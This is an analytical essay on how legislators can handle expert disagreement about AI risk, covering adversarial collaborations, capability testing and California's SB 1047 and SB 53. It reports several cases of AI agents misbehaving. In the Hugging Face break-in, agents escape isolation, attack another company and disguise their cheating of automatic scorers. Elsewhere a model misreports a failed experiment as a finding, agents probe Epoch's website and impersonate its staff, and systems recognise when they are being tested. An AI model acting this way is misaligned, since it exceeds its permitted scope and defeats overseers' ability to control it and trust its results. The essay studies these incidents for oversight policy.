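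That outcome seems to be typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports survey responses from 29 people who had taken part in 13 such projects. About a third said that somebody's beliefs had changed, a quarter said that nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. No one reported that the results favoured the opponent's theory over their own. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and most rated the work above their other research. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey does not cover people whose collaborations collapsed.

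Opponents with very different theories can struggle to find anything worth testing. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, researchers from one such project on consciousness warn that searching for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises. The test may then concern a side issue, so a theory can fail it without much damage. Hinton and LeCun could easily agree on a test of next year's chatbots that had little to do with whether people will keep control of later systems.

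### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other in its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who had researched the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

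The groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and could question experts on the risk. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

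| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

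#### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by about 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250, of which 33 received quick forecasts and four received detailed ones.

A good crux is likely to move somebody's estimate a long way, but the person can't know beforehand in which direction. Suppose a concerned participant estimates the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average out at the present one:

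0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they did not, the participant should change the estimate now. By the organisers' measure, this crux would be 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. At least half of each group found a question that informative.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics cared little for theoretical arguments, but a demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without one. On average, though, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to this crux but doesn't obviously settle it, because breaking into another company's systems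 is not the same as surviving independently.

Other leading cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human aims would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities hardly mattered to either group.

Governments should worry that settling capability claims may not resolve the dispute, because both groups already agreed on a major one. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would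 cause some severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

The organisers picked participants because they disagreed, not to represent the field, and included few technical sceptics like LeCun. The sceptics who took part gave low probabilities but were not complacent. A legislature could learn more from one sceptic's remark than from either median estimate. The sceptic wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

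### What two rival camps could sign

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop where people from rival camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed it for "AI 2027", and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for "AI as Normal Technology".

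Some of their 11 points of agreement were conditional. All five accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems at least as capable as top humans at virtually everything. They also accepted that the world would not be normal at all if such systems arrived and spread within a decade. They disagreed about whether that was likely. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such systems would have to learn from slow experience in the real world, while the other three expected AI to speed up its own development.

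The policy points are more useful to a legislator. Although the two camps hadn't settled who was right about superintelligence, both wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine their systems, and governments to build up their own technical expertise. They also agreed that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

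The shared forecasts became outdated much sooner. In the same statement, all five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that strong AGI would probably not have arrived. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Opponents who agree on a forecast have usually corrected each other's more obvious mistakes, but they can share a mistake as easily as any other committee.

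### Choosing the critics and the judge

| | Who picked the critics | Who judged | Agreed test | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes team, 1976 | Bush and the board that wanted the review | Nobody independent | None | Leaks, then the report once officials declassified it |
| Climate Working Group, 2025 | The energy secretary | Nobody, until the National Academies stepped in | None | A draft at once, the records after a lawsuit |
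| Kahneman and Hertwig, 2001 | The opponents themselves | An arbiter, who refereed but gave no verdict | Experiments that both had agreed on | A joint paper |
| AI risk project, 2023 | The organisers, who recruited equal numbers from each side | Moderators for the debate, events for the forecasts | Cruxes that resolve by 2030 | The forecasts and reasons, under aliases |

A one-sided team of critics can do useful work if someone independent evaluates its findings. It would not have mattered how partisan the Climate Working Group's five members were if the National Academies had judged their claims before the EPA cited them. A balanced team offers less protection than it seems to if its sponsor has already chosen the conclusion.

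The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balance and openness, but not an independent judge or an agreed test. Enforcement was also slow, as Young ruled six months after the EPA had first used the report. A future administration could assemble five AI sceptics, or five alarmed former employees, to support a decision it had already made. Even if it obeyed the Act, nobody would have to say whether their claims were true.

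Getting both sides to take part may be harder than finding a judge. In each of his trials, Mazur found that the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be persuaded. Whichever camp the government is listening to on AI will probably see little to gain from a fair contest. A congressional committee could change that with little effort by asking rival witnesses for a joint list of agreed and disputed facts before they testify.

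## Testing the claim instead of weighing the experts

Policymakers can settle some factual disputes without relying on expert opinion. If one researcher says that AI agents can do a week of a junior analyst's work and another says they can't, a government can give agents that work and check the results. For this, the government needs people who know how to run a fair test, and usually a company willing to let them use the system.

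### From a claim to a score

Testers first make the claim specific enough to be proved wrong. "AI can do research" is too vague, so they state which system will do what kind of research, how many attempts and how much help it will get, and whose work it must match.

Testing a capability claim also requires access to the model. Anyone can test the version a company sells. Testers who want to know whether a model could help somebody make a weapon need more access, because the public version will probably refuse to answer, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. They may also want to test a model before its release or read the reasoning it writes while it works. The company decides whether to give them this access, unless the law requires otherwise.

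The tasks should resemble the work the claim describes, and the model should not have seen them in training. People do the same tasks for comparison, since a score of 65% means little until we know what a competent person would get. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a research plan is any good. The testers publish the results in enough detail for critics to find flaws.

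A government learns more from a test that an AI system passes than from one it fails. A system that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools, so a test only establishes a minimum for what the system can do.

The scoring rule matters too, as METR's best-known measure shows. METR fits a curve to how often an AI system succeeds at tasks that take people longer and longer. Suppose a model has even odds on tasks that take a person four hours, and its odds halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

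odds of success = 4 hours ÷ length of the task

The model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. It reaches a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. An enthusiast could cite this curve to tell a committee that the model handles four-hour tasks, and a sceptic could cite the same curve to say that it is dependable for two minutes.

### Who gets to test the models

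Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of the government's science department and employs its own technical staff. It has tested models by agreement with the companies, because it began without legal power to demand access.

AISI has used researchers' disagreements to decide what to test. According to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the institute paid Epoch AI to explore why researchers' predictions about the automation of their own work differ so much. In the resulting report, Owen (2024) found that researchers disagreed substantially about timing, and he collected their suggestions for tests. A legislature could commission the same kind of study before calling witnesses.

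The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also began as an AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release, and by the end of that year it and the British institute had jointly tested one model from each company. CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of such models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. That result suited the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and this is a reason to want other testers to repeat the evaluation.

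In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. The companies can decline. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman then lobbied Congress to keep testing voluntary. He wanted more money for the Commerce Department's testing and more government scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons, but no requirement for official approval. OpenAI benefits from that arrangement, but more testing would help legislators judge capability claims even if nobody had the power to block a release.

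The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses.

METR and Epoch AI are non-profits with no legal powers. Epoch mostly tests models that are already on sale, so it needs little permission. METR often wants to see what happens inside a company, on terms that vary a lot. It had 11 weeks for its work on Anthropic's rate of progress, but its staff spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

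### Can AI do Epoch's work?

The most alarming forecasts rest on the claim that AI can take over AI research. Epoch has tested a version of that claim on work its own staff do.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 test in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

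Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

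One of the failures is especially relevant to claims about automated research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a supervisor who read only the summary might have believed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. But two Claude models matched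 a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An official who relied on the index would have thought the two leading models were interchangeable. The index had hidden differences before. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 overall against 164 for Fable 5.1, but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering.

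Other realistic tasks can produce a different winner. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test of 206 tasks in fields where it expects advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, but calls it bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, but a government that asks only which model is most capable will get an answer that depends on who chose the tasks.

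Epoch's results partly support both sides. They are evidence against the claim that AI can already replace researchers, but the AI Futures Project doesn't make that claim. It forecasts that the change is still to come, and the leading score rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, though the rounds may not be strictly comparable. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The test is small, and the graders were judging whether AI could do work like their own, so it would be worth having another organisation repeat it.

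Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors ran a test closer to the centre of the dispute, on whether agents can do open-ended AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives the answer in its title. It also explains why the remaining human work matters so much, using a rule from computing called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share still done at the old speed + share AI does ÷ how much faster AI does it)

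If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005)), but if it does 99% of the work that much faster, the whole process becomes about 50 times as fast. People who agree on how good AI is at coding can still expect very different futures because they disagree about how much of research resembles coding. Kapoor has taken a side in this dispute, so it would help if someone from the other side had agreed to the test beforehand.

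Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, but they are useful because the tests behind METR's measure leave out much of research, and forecasters are tempted to extend whichever trend is easiest to measure.

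### The Hugging Face break-in

LeCun and Kokotajlo have each used the break-in of July 2026 to support what they already believed. Unusually, outsiders have seen a good deal of the evidence. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, read or sampled about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

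METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

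Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they worked hard to disguise their cheating from the scorer. At least one agent refused to take part. A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it described another agent's activity as malicious.

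#### Six days, on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice, partly to fill data gaps they had pointed out, for a total of six days. It also set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators' remit did not let them assess several things a legislator would want to know, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either.

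OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted computing credits they valued at roughly $400,000. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing choices. That admission is the best argument for giving investigators a legal right of access.

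AI did much of the reading, because three people could not get through that many long records in the time they had. METR and Redwood Research call these tools "often-unreliable". Some readers objected that a model involved in the incident had helped to analyse it. This is a fair concern, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. However, the broad findings also rest on messages and reasoning that the investigators quote.

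#### Two readings of the same records

LeCun's statement that the agents did what they were asked to do is hard to accept as it stands, because the attack was outside their tasks according to their own reasoning. He is right in the narrower sense that the agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them.

He also called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, as Constantin reports. The agents could communicate when they should have been isolated, which supports his view. But the investigators were not allowed to judge the safeguards, so their report can't show whether ordinary good engineering would have prevented the incidents.

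Kokotajlo told the Senate that today's AI systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones they were given, and sometimes hide it. The first claim fits the investigation well. The second needs qualifying, because the agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer and rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. He fears that in a year or two, with more capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late". This fear gets some support from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the delay at a week or more.

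The records partly settle what the agents did and why. LeCun and Kokotajlo can accept all of that and still disagree, because LeCun is talking about the quality of one company's sandboxes and Kokotajlo is talking about agents that don't exist yet. A further test could narrow their disagreement. LeCun, or an engineer he trusts, could approve a sandbox, and testers could give each new generation of agents some impossible tasks inside it. Both men would write down beforehand how often they expected the agents to escape.

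### What a test can settle

Testing works best for finding out what AI can do now. Even then, the results apply only to the tasks tested and to very similar ones.

When a claim is about what AI will do by some future date, a test adds one more point to a trend, and researchers can still disagree about where the trend leads. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch, consider how much faster AI would advance if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. They are probably right that an experiment would teach us more than further argument, but it would have to use today's systems, and anyone forecasting from the result would have to assume that it applies to future systems.

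Testing can show that a system is able to do something harmful, and sometimes that it will, but not that it never will. If testers run an agent 1,000 times and it never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of runs, because a higher rate would have produced at least one incident in more than 95% of such tests. A company that runs the agent a million times a day could still have up to about 3,000 incidents daily. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

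Governments cannot decide what to do about a danger from test results alone. Legislators who all accept that agents escaped from a well-built sandbox in 2% of trials can still disagree about whether to license the developers.

### Why the tests themselves may mislead

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several problems with measurement. Evaluation methods are underdeveloped, the leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and the institutions that should provide independent assessments "remain embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all.

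One weakness of current methods is that tests stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. Even a much better model can hardly score higher, so an official who saw scores level off might conclude that progress had stalled.

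Many tests also have flaws from the start. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not assess the other four because they did not provide enough information.

A model may also score well because it saw the answers, or a lot of advice, during training. Epoch's researchers worried about this when they tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that people have discussed online for years. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The researchers then tested it on the sequel, which came out only in 2026, and it won 35% at the hardest setting. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games at the original's hardest setting and 95% at the sequel's, which is easier, so the model's two scores aren't directly comparable. But a model that had merely memorised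 the old game should have done badly at the new one.

A system that recognises when someone is testing it is harder to correct for. Kokotajlo told the senators that the Hugging Face agents had apparently had reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they followed human intentions. He expects that test behaviour will soon provide "almost no evidence" about how systems will act in new situations. That seems too strong for tests of ability, since a model that solves a difficult problem has shown that it can. The objection is more serious for tests of good behaviour, because a system can pass them by behaving well only during the test.

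Testers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, for example with real accounts and internet access. But then a mistake can harm outsiders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about three events in October 2026, when agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data.

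Dependence on the companies may be the hardest problem for governments to fix without new laws. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. One reader of the Hugging Face report wanted companies to allow the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a plane crash, when it can demand evidence and the airline can't edit its findings. The reader thought legislation should require this access if companies don't allow it.

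Testing before release would not have been enough in this case. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Under the executive order, companies are asked to hand over models in the month before public release, so even a fully compliant company would have had no reason to hand over this one.

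## Laws written while the experts still disagree

Legislators can rarely wait for a decisive test. California, the European Union and the White House have all adopted rules or agreements on frontier models since 2024, while Hinton and LeCun still disagreed about almost everything that might justify them.

### Acting early or waiting

A government facing an evidence dilemma may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, or wait until it is too late. The International AI Safety Report, which made the term familiar, says that sudden leaps in capability could make waiting especially risky with AI.

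Waiting did less damage with older technologies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and that the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. People died because of the delay, but each crash was a separate event. Officials also had better statistics after every year of crashes, whereas nobody can collect statistics on human extinction.

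Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a government should demand. In 2024 seventeen of them argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They included Arvind Narayanan and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the deep-learning boom. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive because governments may never get the evidence without them. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because neither rules out adopting a low-burden measure on limited evidence. The amount of proof a rule needs depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

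### A rule that both sides could vote for

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $500 billion. A sceptic who puts its probability at 0.1% expects a loss of $0.5 billion, while an alarmed expert who puts it at 20% expects a loss of $100 billion.

The legislature is considering two rules. A strict rule, such as requiring a licence for frontier models, costs 1 unit and halves the risk. A reporting rule costs 0.04 units and cuts the risk by a tenth, because officials hear about some near misses in time to prevent something worse.

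expected benefit = loss × probability × share of the risk removed

| | Cost | Expected benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Expected benefit if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 1 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Reporting rule | 0.04 | 0.05 | 10 |

The sceptic would vote against the strict rule but would narrowly favour the reporting rule. The alarmed expert would vote for either. A legislature divided between these two views could therefore pass the reporting rule without deciding who is right.

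For the sceptic, though, the benefit of the reporting rule only narrowly exceeds its cost. If the reports removed only a twentieth of the risk, the benefit at 0.1% would be 0.025, which is less than the cost. The reporting rule breaks even at a probability of 0.08% and the strict rule at 0.4%. Jensen Huang, who puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, should reject both. Measures that make sense "on either side's beliefs" do so only over a range of beliefs, and there will always be some people whose beliefs fall outside that range.

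The alarmed expert also gives up far more than the sceptic by accepting the compromise. She estimates a net gain of 49 units from the strict rule and about 10 from the reporting rule, so settling for the reporting rule means losing about 39 units of expected benefit.

#### Averaging the beliefs

A legislature could instead combine the two estimates using one of the pooling rules for experts' probabilities, and act on the result. An equally weighted average gives a probability of about 10%. The strict rule then has an expected benefit of 25 units and is easily the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%, which also favours the strict rule.

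The problem is that the sceptic's opinion matters so little. A legislator who is 98% sure the sceptic is right would still estimate the risk at about 0.5%, enough to make the strict rule slightly better than the reporting rule. When the possible loss is enormous, an expert can win almost any vote by naming a high probability, and legislators cannot reliably judge how much weight that expert deserves.

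#### Preparing for the worst case

Another approach is to judge each option by the most pessimistic belief that still seems credible, which here is 20%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 100 units, compared with about 90 for the reporting rule and 51 for the strict rule, so the strict rule is again the best option.

This approach gives the sceptic's estimate no weight. A legislature following it would adopt the strict rule even at a cost of 40 units, which, if the sceptic is right, would avoid an expected loss of only 0.25. The approach also doesn't specify which pessimistic estimates count as credible. Roman Yampolskiy's published estimate, for example, is 99.9%. Strict rules also have worst cases, such as delaying a medicine by ten years.

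Both methods favour the strict rule in this example, so the case for the reporting rule is more political than mathematical. Only the reporting rule would have both experts' support. The reports might also help show which expert is right, and the legislature could add the strict rule later if they were worrying enough, though this would work only if the warnings came before the catastrophe.

### California's first attempt

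In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that came closer to the strict rule. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations) and cost more than $100 million.

Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from certain weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage if the cause was a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI system acting largely by itself. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have needed the ability to shut their models down, a yearly outside audit, and a way to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. A new Board of Frontier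 Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

The senior researchers split over SB 1047 much as they split over AI itself. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". LeCun and Andrew Ng publicly opposed it. OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

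In their letter, the four professors told sceptics that if the risks are science fiction, "companies should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". Their argument implies that the bill should cost companies little if the danger is imaginary. This is true of liability for a catastrophe that never happens, but companies must pay for audits, tests and lawyers whether or not the danger exists.

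In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that those costs would be large. She said that developers can't predict every use of their models, that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter programmers from building on open models, and that universities would suffer most because they depend on such models. She called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

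Nine days later, Bengio (2024) answered in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that the shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control. The bill's text supports him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting grand claims about today's AI, also took Bengio's side, which shows that someone can think poorly of the technology and still want it regulated. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus pointed out that developers did not have to foresee every use, only to take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms.

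Li's case on open models was stronger than her kill-switch argument suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener defended the bill partly by arguing that anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model would escape the main duties. But the bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care that such modifications did not make the model dangerous. A company can't supervise what strangers do with a model that anyone can download, so the legally safest choice might have been not to publish one.

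Neither columnist was a detached observer. Li had recently co-founded an AI company, and *Fortune*, which ran both columns, disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's.

### The veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

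Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main complaint was that the bill sorted models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also hold large models to strict standards even for trivial tasks.

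The first half of that complaint supports a broader bill and the second half a narrower one. The two are consistent only if size is a poor guide to danger, which may well be true. But regulators in 2024 had no better measure that a company could apply before training a model. Newsom wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but he could not have learned from any such analysis whether Hinton or LeCun was right about the next decade.

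### An expert group led by an opponent of the bill

Newsom then asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to help California find a better approach. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, runs the Carnegie Endowment, and Chayes is a dean at Berkeley. Li had been one of the best-known opponents of the bill Newsom had just vetoed. On the face of it, choosing her to help lead the review resembled the choice of Richard Pipes to review the CIA's estimates.

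The group followed a much better procedure than Pipes did. It published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and received them from more than 60 people and organisations. Bengio and Narayanan reviewed the draft. The final version, dated 17 June, summarises the main criticisms but doesn't name the critics.

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report for the three leaders, recorded that some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away and that others expected society-wide harm within months. They did not try to settle this scientific dispute, but looked for policies that would produce better evidence. They argued for publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, letting outsiders evaluate models, and reporting incidents.

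Incident reporting is closest to the cheap rule in the example, because a company bears most of the cost only when something goes wrong. But the writers warned that doctors and companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable events, so that officials would not get more reports than they could handle, and widening it later.

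The California Report on Frontier AI Policy rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. It argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage. It also reported that the evidence had grown in the three months since its draft. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

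Bengio, Hinton and their co-signers predicted in August 2024 that dropping the bill's basic measures would look like a mistake "within a year". They were partly right, since the models became markedly more capable. No catastrophe of the kind the bill described happened in that year, but that is very weak evidence about a risk that even the professors expected to take years to materialize.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

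In July 2025 Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to incorporate the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two texts, using the copy of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
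|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Dropped, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders helped assess each new model |
| Checks on big customers of computing centres | Required | Dropped |
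| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | Dropped |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required of large developers, who must also follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
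| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Wiener dropped the provisions that might have required a court to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, a question on which Bengio and LeCun would have testified against each other. He kept most of the provisions that make companies disclose what they know. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the result in a joint statement, reproduced in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

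SB 53 kept one disputed provision, thresholds based on size, almost unchanged. It uses computing power and company revenue. Newsom had objected to size thresholds, and the expert group had advised using computing power only as a first filter. The group had also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build an influential model. Newsom may have accepted in 2025 what he had rejected in 2024 because a badly chosen threshold probably does less harm when the companies above it face paperwork instead of a ban on release.

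SB 53 is also tougher than SB 1047 in that it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. These summaries could cover a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

It is much less clear that the law required OpenAI to report the break-in itself. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as a death, an injury or a catastrophe with particular causes, or as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in killed nobody, and investigators found that the agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer, though a lawyer could argue the point either way. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the break-in would have fitted it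 more easily.

The narrow definition follows the expert group's advice to start with a short list, but it excludes many of the near misses that would help show whose theory is right. The law keeps individual reports confidential, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year.

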